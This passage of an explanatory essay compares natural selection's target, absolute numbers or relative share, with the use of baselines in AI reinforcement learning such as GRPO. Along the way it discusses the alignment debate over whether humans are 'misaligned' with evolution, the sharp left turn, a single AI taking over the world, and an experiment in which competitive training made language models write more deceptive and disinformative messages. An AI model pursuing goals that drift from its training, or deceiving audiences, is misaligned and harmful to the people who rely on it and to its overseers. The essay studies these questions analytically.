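where $E$ means the average over years. The term $E[V/W]$ is the new behaviour's expected relative fitness. If the genotype already has the highest possible geometric mean, no switch can improve it, so no behaviour can have an expected relative fitness above 1. The geometric mean of absolute numbers and the ordinary average of relative numbers therefore identify the same strategy.

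In the earlier example, that strategy is a mixture. Suppose each member of a new genotype has a one-in-six chance of developing as the variable type and otherwise develops as the steady type. The genotype averages about 1.83 offspring in a bad year and 2.2 in a good one. Its geometric mean is about 2.008, slightly above the steady type's 2, so it would slowly take over.

Within this mixed population, the variable individuals average 2.1 offspring and the steady ones 2, but both have an expected relative fitness of exactly 1, because the variable individuals' extra young are born in good years, when everyone has more. The steady ones seem to sacrifice themselves for their genotype only when offspring are counted in absolute numbers. Expected relative fitness, Grafen's measure, also gives individuals a quantity that they can be said to maximise, whereas the geometric mean is a property of a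 whole genotype.

This is good evidence that relative fitness helps explain individual behaviour, but weaker evidence that selection optimises share, because the same strategy also gives the genotype the fastest typical growth in numbers. The result also depends on the mixture being available. If mutation could produce only the two pure types, the variable type would have an expected relative fitness of 1.05 in a steady population, and the steady type would have 1.31 in a variable one. Each would appear able to invade the other, but the steady type would usually win.

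### When the geometric mean is not enough

The geometric mean also ignores the risk that a new type will disappear before it becomes common. Smith and colleagues simulated this risk by introducing a new seed type into a population in which a fifth of the seeds germinated each year. The new type's geometric mean growth was highest when about 80% of its seeds germinated, but its probability of invading was highest at a much lower germination rate. Keeping more seeds dormant slowed its growth but reduced the swings in its numbers. Smith and colleagues used tiny populations, averaging roughly 25 to 80 adults, to make chance more important. The difference would be smaller in a large population, although every new mutation still starts with only one copy.

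Smith and colleagues also warn against taking the geometric mean of relative fitness instead of absolute fitness. They cite *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* (Kim, 2023), which modelled two alleles in a population with a refuge, such as a seed bank, where the alleles made no difference to survival. Outside the refuge, the new allele's fitness relative to the old one's rose and fell over a ten-generation cycle with a geometric mean of 1, so the two alleles looked evenly matched.

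Kim kept these relative fitnesses the same but changed which allele's absolute fitness fluctuated. When both alleles' fitnesses fluctuated equally in opposite directions, each allele moved towards half of the population. When only the new allele's fitness fluctuated, that allele took over completely if crowding was weak, but approached about half if crowding was strong. The outcome therefore could not be predicted from the relative fitnesses alone.

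The refuge explains the difference. Suppose an allele's numbers outside it grow by a factor of 4/3 in one season and shrink by a factor of 3/4 in the next, which leaves them unchanged overall. If half the copies are in the refuge each season, where their numbers stay constant, the factors for the whole population become 7/6 and 7/8. Their product is 49/48, so the allele gains about 2% every two seasons, while an allele that doesn't fluctuate gains nothing. When crowding is weak, the fluctuating allele therefore replaces the steady one, although a biologist would expect the opposite from bet-hedging. The population's size then swings more widely.

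Genetic drift, the change in allele shares that comes from luck, causes another problem in small populations. In *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift*, Song and Zhang (2023) simulated a population of 1,000 in which a mutant had a relative fitness of 1.01 until it reached a share of 99%, and 0.9 above that. In one run the mutant took over, even though the geometric mean of its relative fitness was about 0.994. Selection helped it while it was spreading and opposed it only when it was nearly universal, when selection has little effect on shares and luck matters more.

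Song and Zhang suggest replacing the geometric mean with an "effective fitness" based on the average change in share that selection is expected to cause in each generation. In their simulations, this measure summarised the effect of selection better. But it is defined by changes in share, so its accuracy can't show that selection optimises share.

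## Whether humans count as a success or a failure of selection

There are about eight billion humans, yet in many countries couples have fewer children than they need to replace themselves. Some writers on AI regard the size of the population as a success for natural selection, while others regard the choice to have few children as a sign that humans have departed from whatever selection favoured. The two sides agree on most of the facts but use different measures of success, which they often don't state.

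They also combine several separate questions. Humans may be numerous even if individual people don't act to raise their genetic share, and a person may raise that share without wanting to. For example, a king who fathers a hundred children may care only about sex or power.

### The case that humans pursue other things

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of disaster from advanced AI, have long argued that humans don't pursue genetic fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares makes two claims. The first, which he hopes nobody will dispute, is that humans don't literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it for other things. The second, which he admits is more open to argument, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value genetic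 fitness.

Soares supports the first claim with imaginary offers that a true fitness-maximiser would accept. In one, a surgeon replaces a person's enjoyment of scenery and paintings with a reasoning module that does the same useful work more efficiently, such as steering them towards safe places with plenty of food. If the loss makes the person less attractive to partners, the surgeon adds enough charm to compensate. Soares would refuse, and expects that most people would too. They would also refuse to die and let something else use their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as physics allows.

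Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, *A lot of people want kids* answers the objection that people do care about having children. It argues that humans have accepted every technology that gave them more of what they like, including tasty food and sex without reproduction. Nobody can yet give up their genome in exchange for a longer and healthier life, but such a trade looks physically possible, which bodes badly for genetic fitness in the long run. Soares and Yudkowsky fear that an AI with some concern for friendliness would eventually find its own equivalent of birth control and pursue a version of friendliness that no human would want.

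Both writers tend to describe the score as a count. Soares asks whether people weigh the surgeon's offer by how many more children they and their relatives would have. In an older essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who seems to consider only how many copies a gene produces. Whether the score is a count or a share hardly matters for a claim about people's motives, because few people consciously pursue either, but it does matter for a claim that humans have done well or badly.

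### Counting humans

Jacob Cannell reached the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a stage at which an AI's abilities increase sharply but its good behaviour fails to carry over. Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but thinks it supports optimism. He measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define humans. On a scale where an extinct species scores 0 and a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. With eight billion humans, that implies fewer than 800,000 individuals in a typical great ape species.

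Cannell thinks critics such as Soares focus on a detail of the design and ignore the result. A real failure, in his view, would be a species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out. If such failures were common, archaeologists should have found ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, but they haven't.

The absence of ruins is weak evidence because it has other explanations. A commenter who disagreed with Cannell suggested that intelligent species may be so rare that there was nothing to find, or that they may usually move beyond biology, so that the first one is also the last. The commenter found a combination of these more likely than Cannell's explanation, which is that such failures are rare. Human survival alone also can't show how often intelligent species survive because, as Cannell grants, humans could not be here to discuss the matter if their own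 line had failed.

Cannell says that the exact score makes no difference, because humans succeed by any reasonable measure. That is roughly true of measures of abundance. One commenter preferred total body mass, by which only cattle beat humans, and only because humans breed them for food. But it isn't true of share. Suppose an allele had a share of 50% when there were 10,000 humans and has a share of 1% today, when there are 8 billion. With two copies of the gene per person, the allele has gone from 10,000 copies to 160 million. Its count has grown 16,000-fold, while its share has fallen by a factor of fifty.

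The strongest opposition to Cannell came from TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, who replied that evolution only promotes genes that increase their relative frequency in the breeding population. TekhneMakre described an imaginary gene, much like allele A, that helps its carriers a little but harms the whole species, and another that does the reverse. The first takes over whether or not the species survives. TekhneMakre added that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species still has room to grow, but that the species soon fills its habitat. Humans are unusual because their technology has repeatedly made more room.

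Another commenter found the share score absurd, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten could still get a perfect score by reaching 100%. Models of evolutionary suicide weaken this objection, because they show that selection may not prevent extinction. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, where a gene that ruins its population will lose. TekhneMakre thought that far more of the selection that shaped humans happened within the gene pool. Frank's formula supports TekhneMakre, since rare competition between groups has little effect unless the members of each group are nearly identical.

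### Whether a high count shows that goals agree

The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where Cannell set out his argument in symbols. Let $B(W)$ be how well a state of the world, $W$, satisfies human brains, and $E(W)$ how high it scores on genetic fitness. For about ten thousand years, people have reshaped the world to raise $B$:

$$W_T = \mathrm{opt}(W_0, B)$$

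Here $W_0$ is the world at the start and $W_T$ is the world today. Yet $E(W_T)$ is enormous. Cannell concludes that any difference between the two goals had only a small effect.

This conclusion is too strong. Food, medicine and power are useful for almost any goal. People who cared only about making beautiful pottery would still want farms, and farms feed more people, so the number of gene copies would rise anyway. TekhneMakre makes this point, arguing that such successes can't count as alignment and that we can learn what people want only by looking at what they do when they are free of these practical needs.

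TekhneMakre called the growth in DNA copies temporary, and Cannell objected that this was assuming the disaster TekhneMakre was supposed to prove. Cannell is right that a predicted extinction isn't evidence. But TekhneMakre doesn't need the prediction, because people's present choices and stated wishes are evidence about their goals. The growth in numbers does show that human goals have so far been compatible with a large population.

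Cannell also argues that we should judge the species, not the individual. Many individuals in every species fail to reproduce, and selection depends on such failures. A population can be well aligned even if almost none of its members are, because their different aims partly cancel out. He accepts that this protection would disappear if a single AI suddenly took over the world. He compares that case to one medieval person gaining magical powers, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. His optimism about humanity therefore depends on power being spread among many people.

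### A score on which no species can win

When fitness is measured relative to the average for the species, the mean is 1 now, as it was when there were 10,000 humans, and it stays at 1 however birth rates change. So neither the eight billion people Cannell cites nor the falling birth rates his critics mention can show that humans as a whole succeed or fail by this measure.

Biologists sometimes divide each type's fitness by that of the fittest type instead, as Kaj Sotala notes in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. The mean is then below 1 whenever types differ in fitness, but it depends only on how unequal they are. It would stay the same if everyone had ten times as many children.

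A couple can score above or below the average, and the score depends heavily on other people. If a couple has two children who survive and have families of their own, and their descendants go on having two each, each of the parents' allele copies leaves one copy on average in every generation.

| Average surviving children per couple | Relative fitness of a couple with two | Population after five generations | Share of the couple's alleles after five generations |
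|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 32 times as large | one thirty-second of the original |
| 2 | 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.4 | 1.43 | about 17% of the original | about six times the original |

The couple's behaviour and expected number of copies are the same in every row. The family's share of the population falls quickly when other couples average four children, but grows when they average 1.4, even though the population is then shrinking by 30% a generation.

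TekhneMakre says that humans obviously fail to maximise the relative frequency of their genes, given the opportunities they have. That makes sense for any one person, but the same arithmetic rules it out for the species as a whole. If couples average two children and one couple has eight, that couple's relative fitness is about 4. But if every couple has eight, each couple's relative fitness is 1 and the population has quadrupled. The members of a species can't raise their average share, so they can't collectively miss an opportunity to do so.

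A wider baseline would give humans a relative score as a species. By Cannell's figures, they make up more than 99.9% of all living great apes, so their share of that group has risen enormously. Cannell's score is also a comparison, since he sets the typical ape species at 1. But humans don't exchange alleles with gorillas, and they compete with many animals that aren't apes. The comparison with great apes is striking, but it doesn't show that selection acted on humans' share of that group.

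### Contraception and sperm donation

Evidence can show whether individuals act to raise their genetic share. Sperm donation is a good test, because it may give a man many children whom he doesn't have to raise. If people average two surviving children each, a man with two has a relative fitness of 1, and 20 more through donation would raise it to 11. A man who cared above all about his genetic share would find this irresistible, and one commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* suggested that such men would pay their life savings to donate.

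Few men behave like this. Cannell points to some who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, and others who have committed serious crimes to father children this way. TekhneMakre accepts that these men probably do pursue genetic fitness, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but considers all of them rare. Cannell also offers Elon Musk's many children as evidence of a drive that works without conscious planning. TekhneMakre replies that Musk could have had far more through sperm donation.

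This is a better test of selection for share than of selection for numbers. If a woman would otherwise have used another donor, a man's decision to donate changes whose alleles her child carries but not how many children are born. If every man became eager to donate, the number of women who wanted donors would stay the same and the average man would gain nothing, much as the average peacock gained nothing when all of them grew longer tails.

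Contraception usually lowers both the number of descendants people leave and those descendants' share of the population, but limiting births may leave a mother with more descendants. If she bears ten children and can keep only a quarter of them alive, she raises 2.5 on average. If she bears six and half survive, she raises three.

Sotala uses evidence about foragers to argue that people have long limited the size of their families. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache of Paraguay, who had to carry and guard their children in a dangerous forest, killed about a fifth of them. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide, often when the mother hadn't yet settled with a partner. Farmers, whose children can work, have larger families. Sotala infers that humans evolved to weigh having children against other things according to circumstances,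 and still do. He also mentions Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers.

This evidence undermines the story in which people had sex, babies followed automatically, and contraception broke the link. Human babies die without years of care, so a desire for sex was never enough on its own to leave descendants. But the evidence doesn't show that today's small families maximise anyone's descendants. In a rich country nearly all children survive, so a healthy couple that stops at one or two could usually raise more. A commenter who replied to Sotala at length made the similar point that the old desires remain but now lead to fewer and fewer children.

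Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagree about whether the reason for childlessness matters. Cannell says that, for selection, an early death and a decision not to have children are equivalent failures of different organs. TekhneMakre asks whether the person would have had more children if they had tried. Each is right about a different question. The reason doesn't change the person's direct contribution to the next generation, which is zero either way, but it does show what the person was trying to do.

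### Selection among people who choose

Some of Cannell's commenters expected selection to correct low birth rates. They argued that if people differ genetically in how much they want children, alleles that strengthen that desire should spread. One commenter replied that cultures change much faster than allele frequencies, and that fertility has so far fallen in one society after another as their economies developed.

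Even without cultural change, a gain in share may not be enough to stop a decline. Suppose carriers of an allele average 1.5 surviving children, so that each copy leaves 0.75 copies per generation, while each copy of the alternative leaves 0.70. If the allele starts with 100 of 1,000 copies, it has 75 of 705 a generation later, so its share grows from 10% to 10.6% even though it has fewer copies. If nothing else changed, it would need about 32 generations to reach half of all copies, by which time a population of eight billion would have fallen to about 160,000. Selection can reverse the decline only if some available type leaves enough children to replace itself.

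Nobody expects birth rates to stay fixed for so long, but the example shows why selection may be active in a shrinking population. To look for this kind of change, geneticists can find many alleles that are slightly more common in people with a certain trait, combine them into a score for each person, and compare the scores with how many children people have. Augustine Kong and colleagues used this method in Iceland and reported in 2017 that people with more of the alleles associated with longer education tended to have fewer children, and that those alleles had become slightly rarer over several generations.

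Such a result is evidence that contraception hasn't ended selection, since people still differ in heritable ways that affect how many children they have. It doesn't establish what the alleles do. An allele may be associated with long schooling because of where its carriers' families live or how they raise their children. The result also doesn't show whether humans as a whole are a success or a failure of selection, because whenever one allele loses share, its alternatives gain the same amount.

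### Whether people want a larger share

Many people want children, and some want a large family or care about their bloodline. Cannell therefore rejects the claim that humans don't pursue genetic fitness. He thinks a Sumerian in 1000 BC who lived for the success of his children and kin was explicitly pursuing genetic fitness, even though Hamilton didn't define inclusive fitness until 1964. He considers it pedantic to demand that people have the modern concept in mind. He adds that a brain runs on only about 20 watts and couldn't calculate the genetic effect of every act, so simpler desires are a better design.

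That explains why people rely on simpler desires, but it doesn't make those desires the same as wanting fitness. Soares asks whether parents fundamentally care that their children have genomes. He doubts that most parents would think nearly everything of value had been lost if their children could move to silicon bodies and live well. Adoption already shows that parents can love a child with whom they share no recent ancestry.

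The Sumerian's wishes also fit a count of descendants better than a share of the population. He would be glad to have twenty grandchildren and wouldn't mind if his neighbour had twenty as well. Someone who wanted a larger genetic share would be sorry about the neighbour's grandchildren and pleased that strangers were using contraception. At the extreme, that person would want everyone alive to carry only his or her own alleles. TekhneMakre reports revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up of copies of one person. If the score is share, ordinary human wishes are further from it than Cannell's example suggests.

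How much a gap like this matters depends on what people become able to do. One of Cannell's commenters accepted that the Sumerian's goal is about as close to genetic fitness as anyone could hope for, but doubted that this was close enough. Two goals may lead to the same actions for thousands of years, and then to different ones when a new technology, such as copying a mind into a computer, makes it possible to satisfy one goal without the other.

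### Whether selection had a target to miss

Sotala questions an assumption that most of the others share, that selection was aiming at fitness. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 moths, among which the allele for pale wings has a share of 60%. The breeder 

breeds all 36 of the pale moths, three-quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones, which raises the pale allele's share to 67.5%. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, a copy of the pale allele leaves 45 copies on average and a copy of the dark allele leaves 32.5.

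Those numbers are the alleles' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale wings. It would be odd to say the breeder was optimising for fitness, since whichever colour he preferred would have had the higher fitness. Sotala points out that the arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. Predation by birds favoured dark moths when soot blackened English cities, and pale ones again when the air became cleaner. Sotala therefore describes selection as favouring a changing series of traits, with fitness as a measure of how strongly it favours each.

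On this account, humans still act on the mixture of desires that selection favoured in them, including desires for sex, children and art. A person who chooses art over a third child is following one evolved desire over another. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% had children or wanted them.

The commenter who replied at length accepts most of these facts but objects to the comparison with a breeder. A breeder's choice of colour determines which moths are fit, whereas dark moths in the wild spread because dark wings help them survive and breed in their surroundings. Survival and reproduction therefore explain the whole series of colours. The commenter compares this to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go. A tactic may work against weak opponents and fail against strong ones, but the program's goal is still to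 win. Sotala answers that some reversals in evolution are more drastic. Selection may favour bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, then those that make only the antidote, then those that make neither, and then the original type again. To him, this looks more like rewarding AlphaGo first for winning and later for losing.

Another commenter on the post suggested that a changing target can be rewritten as a fixed one. Animals that move from a cold climate to a warm one face selection for long fur and then for short fur, but a rule such as "long fur if cold, otherwise short" would do well in both places, and some animals do adjust their coats this way. But selection preserves the unused half of such a rule only if the old conditions keep returning. Otherwise that half may be lost, as the yeast lost its immunity to a toxin that had vanished.

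The reply about causes is persuasive, because calling all these traits aids to survival and reproduction explains why they spread, which a list of favoured traits doesn't do. But it doesn't settle whether selection favours number or share, because a dark moth in a sooty wood both leaves more offspring than its pale rivals and gains a larger share of the population at their expense.

Even a full record of the past would not settle what selection favours. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* observed that the history of life so far fits a process that favours copies of physical DNA just as well as one that also favours copies in accurate simulations, or in any material that does the same job. If humans one day moved into computers and simulated their genes there, they would score zero on the first measure and perhaps very high on the others. Soares and Yudkowsky's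 children without DNA would therefore be a failure only on some readings of what selection favoured.

Several people who say that humans depart from evolution's goal don't believe that evolution has one. Soares calls it nonsense to ask whether evolution "wanted" many descendants or many copies of a genome. He thinks this makes the comparison with AI more worrying, because an AI might likewise decide that human wishes were too confused to count as goals. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had also stopped saying that humans were misaligned with evolution's "utility function", a term for a ranking of possible futures from worse to better. TekhneMakre now classes evolution with programs that search for faster chip layouts, which optimise something but have no preferences about the rest of the world.

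TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing but produces an agent that plans and acts for another. Applying the term requires specifying what evolution selected for, but not assuming that evolution wants anything. Humans clearly qualify if it selected for genetic share, since hardly anyone plans their life around that. But if it selected for Sotala's mixture of desires, most people are still pursuing what selection favoured.

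## Whether training an AI system has a baseline

Calling a system "selection-misaligned" requires knowing what the process that made it was selecting for. That is hard to establish for evolution but should be easier for AI training, because engineers define the score. But many training methods subtract an average from the score before using it, much as a geneticist divides by mean fitness. Training could therefore seem to favour whatever beats a comparison group rather than whatever scores well.

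### Subtracting an average from the reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and these probabilities add up to 100%, like the shares of types in a population.

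The policy depends on the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters. Policy-gradient methods, as *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes them, change the parameters in small steps along the gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which it rises fastest. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ and $r(a)$ its reward. The expected reward, $J$, and its gradient are

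$$J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

The gradient is an average over the answers the system would give, so engineers can estimate it by sampling. They let the system answer, work out which change to the parameters would make that answer more likely, and make the change in proportion to the reward.

Now suppose they subtract a fixed number $b$, called a baseline, from every reward. This adds the following term to the expected step:

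$$-\,b\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = -\,b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a) = -\,b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The term is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The baseline therefore doesn't change the average step, and the objective is still the expected reward.

Engineers subtract a baseline because it makes the individual steps less erratic. Suppose a system gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 11 and 10, and one parameter controls the balance between them. Without a baseline, sampling the better answer moves the parameter by +5.5 and sampling the worse one moves it by −5. The average step is +0.25, but the individual steps are large and go in opposite directions. With a baseline of 10.5, both samples move the parameter by +0.25.

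The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the sampled answer. If engineers subtracted each answer's own reward, for instance, the difference would always be zero and the system would learn nothing.

### Scoring answers in groups

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, looks more like selection for share. For each question, the system produces a group of answers, and the baseline is the group's average reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this baseline.

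Suppose a system answers a mathematics question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each reward gives correct answers an advantage of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. If every reward were 10 points higher, the average would be 10.25 and the advantages would be the same. If six of the eight answers had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only +0.25. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, just as the average relative fitness of a population is always 1.

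Including an answer's own reward in the group's average doesn't change the average direction of the training steps, though it seems to break the rule about independence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that the advantage is the same, apart from a constant factor, as if engineers had compared each answer only with the others. With groups of eight, that factor is 7/8, so every step is one-eighth smaller. In the example, a correct answer beats the other seven, whose average reward is 1/7, by 6/7, and its advantage is 7/8 of that, or 0.75.

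In this case, GRPO compares answers without changing the objective. A correct answer earns more credit when the other answers in its group are wrong, but it can't cause them to be wrong.

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (a measure of their spread), which does change the objective.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | After dividing |
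|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.38 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard deviation is small when a question is very hard or very easy for the system. Dividing by it gives such questions extra weight. For example, the division increases the weight of a question that the system gets right once in eight attempts by about 50%, relative to one that it gets right half the time.

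According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), training with large groups now raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. Suppose a change to the network raises success on one question from 50% to 53% and lowers it on another from 2% to 1%. The average success rate goes up by one percentage point. On the new scale, though, the gain is 0.060 and the loss is 0.083, so training would push the network away from the change.

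A correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one on the same question. The division matters only when doing better on one question means doing worse on another. Relative fitness has the same limitation when biologists compare populations.

Liu and colleagues found another unintended effect, unrelated to comparison. GRPO also divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per word than a short wrong one. They argue that this partly explains why systems trained with GRPO write longer and longer answers, which others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their corrected method drops both divisions, and it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer.

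### The same equation as selection

The resemblance between reinforcement learning and natural selection is exact in one case. Many policies use a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Engineers can train such a policy with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the parameters do. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that each step then has a simple form. When the system makes a single choice, it is

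$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{\eta A(a)}}{Z}$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of answer $a$, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\eta A}$ over all the answers. This is the share equation, $p' = pW/\overline{W}$, with $e^{\eta A}$ as the absolute fitness. Subtracting a baseline from every reward multiplies every $e^{\eta A}$ by the same number, which cancels.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\eta = 0.288$, each step multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's by 4/3. If the two start out equally likely, the better answer has a probability of 57.1% after one step and 94.7% after ten. The asexual type that left 2 offspring while its rival left 1.5 had the same shares of the population.

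For small steps, the change in an answer's probability is roughly $\eta\,\pi(a)(r(a) - \overline{r})$, which matches the continuous equation for shares. Biologists and game theorists call that equation the replicator dynamic. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this connection to design a learning method for neural networks. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) starts from selection and shows that it moves the frequencies of types along a natural gradient.

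Training an AI system helps with the question of whether selection optimises share, because it shows that an equation about shares can describe a process whose objective is absolute. A policy gives each possible answer a share of the total probability and has no population size, so an answer can become more probable only if others become less so. Yet training raises the expected reward, which isn't a share of anything. When the rewards are fixed, the replicator dynamic raises the average reward at a rate equal to the variance in reward. This is Fisher's theorem with no remainder, because there is no crowding or mating to undo the gain.

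Engineers more often use the ordinary gradient, which matches selection less closely. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that mixes several fixed behaviours and learns how often to use each. Behaviours that earn less than the highest reward disappear, as they would under selection. But if two tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead over the other. Suppose the system starts by using the tied behaviours 60% and 30% of the time, and a worse one the remaining 10%. Selection would keep the 2-to-1 ratio while the worse one disappeared, whereas the ordinary gradient widens it. Chance differences early in training can therefore influence what a system ends up doing even when the behaviours earn the same reward.

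### When an answer can affect its companions

In the mathematics example, an answer's reward depended only on that answer. Engineers sometimes want the reward to depend on the whole group of answers, for instance to stop a chatbot from giving everyone the same reply. The proof about baselines then fails, because each answer affects the rewards of the others and therefore the average that engineers subtract.

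Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what happens instead. In a group of $K$ answers, GRPO in effect credits each answer with

$$\text{its own reward} - \frac{1}{K-1}\times\text{its effect on the others' total reward}$$

An answer can therefore gain by lowering its companions' rewards. If it lowers its own reward by $c$ and the others' rewards by $h$ in total, it gains when $h > (K-1)c$, which is also the condition for spite in a small population. Gao and colleagues make this comparison, citing Hamilton's work on spite. The formula also has the form of inclusive fitness, with $-1/(K-1)$ as the relatedness between companions.

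Suppose engineers want a chatbot to reproduce the opinions of a country where 60% of people would answer yes to some question and 40% would answer no. Each time the chatbot is asked, it answers twice. Each answer's reward is twice the share of people who hold that opinion, minus 1 if the two answers match.

| Pair of answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and yes | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |
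| No and no | −0.2 and −0.2 | 0 and 0 |
| Yes and no | 1.2 and 0.8 | +0.2 and −0.2 |

The average reward is highest, at 0.52, when the chatbot answers yes 60% of the time, so the engineers have chosen a sensible reward. But the penalty for matching disappears when they subtract the average, because both answers receive it. The chatbot then learns only from pairs in which the answers differ, and those favour yes. If it starts by giving each answer half the time, training moves it towards always answering yes, and its average reward falls from 0.50 to 0.20. In the same way, the allele that shrank its own population spread because it did better than its rival at every step, even though everyone ended up worse off.

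Gao and colleagues tested this prediction by training a language model on survey questions from many countries. After GRPO training with two answers per question, the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test questions. Its squared error against real opinion rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Training without a baseline reduced the error to 0.13. A corrected method, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group, reduced it to 0.08. In terms of Hamilton's rule, this correction treats the answers as clones, with a relatedness of 1.

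Larger groups helped only partly, as GRPO's error stayed at about 0.18 with four or eight answers per question. In a separate test on open-ended requests, again with groups of two answers, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct replies among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts.

The results come from a single 9-billion-parameter model, but Gao and colleagues derived their predictions before running the experiments, and the errors were close to what the mathematics implied. The results suggest checking, for any training method that uses a baseline, whether an answer can change the rewards of those it is compared with. If it can, the comparison becomes part of the objective; otherwise it reduces noise without changing the objective.

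### Rewards for beating a rival

Sometimes the reward is a comparison. In self-play, a program receives 1 for beating a copy of itself and 0 for losing. Its average reward is always one half, however good it becomes, because every win is a loss for a copy. To measure progress, engineers need an opponent that has stopped learning, just as Lenski's team needed the frozen ancestor of its bacteria.

The opponent also changes during training, so a chess opening that beats this month's copy may lose to next month's. If strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, training can cycle through them. Gao and colleagues show that rewards of this kind can leave GRPO without a fixed objective. This way of training is still reasonable for chess, because the engineers want a program that beats its opponents.

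Training on pairwise preferences usually doesn't make a chatbot's reward relative, even though the preferences are comparisons. Engineers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choices by giving each answer a score. When the chatbot trains against the reward model, an answer's score depends only on that answer and the question, so the chatbot can't gain by making other answers worse. If the reward were instead the fraction of a group of answers to the same question that an answer beat, it would fall whenever the others improved.

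Competition for an audience is closer to self-play. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over customers, voters and social media users. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty people simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning message and, in one version, also to predict the audience's comments.

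The version trained on comments beat the untrained model in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests involving new products, candidates and stories. A third language model checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

| Share of messages with each harm | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
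| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The exception is Llama on social media. Fewer of its posts contained disinformation after training, and the simulated users chose them slightly more often than the untrained model's. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. In their summary, El and Zou report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two numbers come from different training methods.

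El and Zou also asked real people to compare sales messages, and they preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This supports the claim that training made the messages more persuasive, but doesn't show whether they were more deceptive.

The experiment is weaker evidence that competition caused the harm, because both training methods rewarded a message for beating another. The results can't show what would have happened if the model had earned a fixed amount for each sale without competing. A lone seller could also gain from a false claim about a silicone case. The reward left out honesty, and that may be enough to explain the result. Competition does matter when the number of customers is fixed. If every seller trained this way, the average seller would win no more customers than before, and customers would read more false claims.

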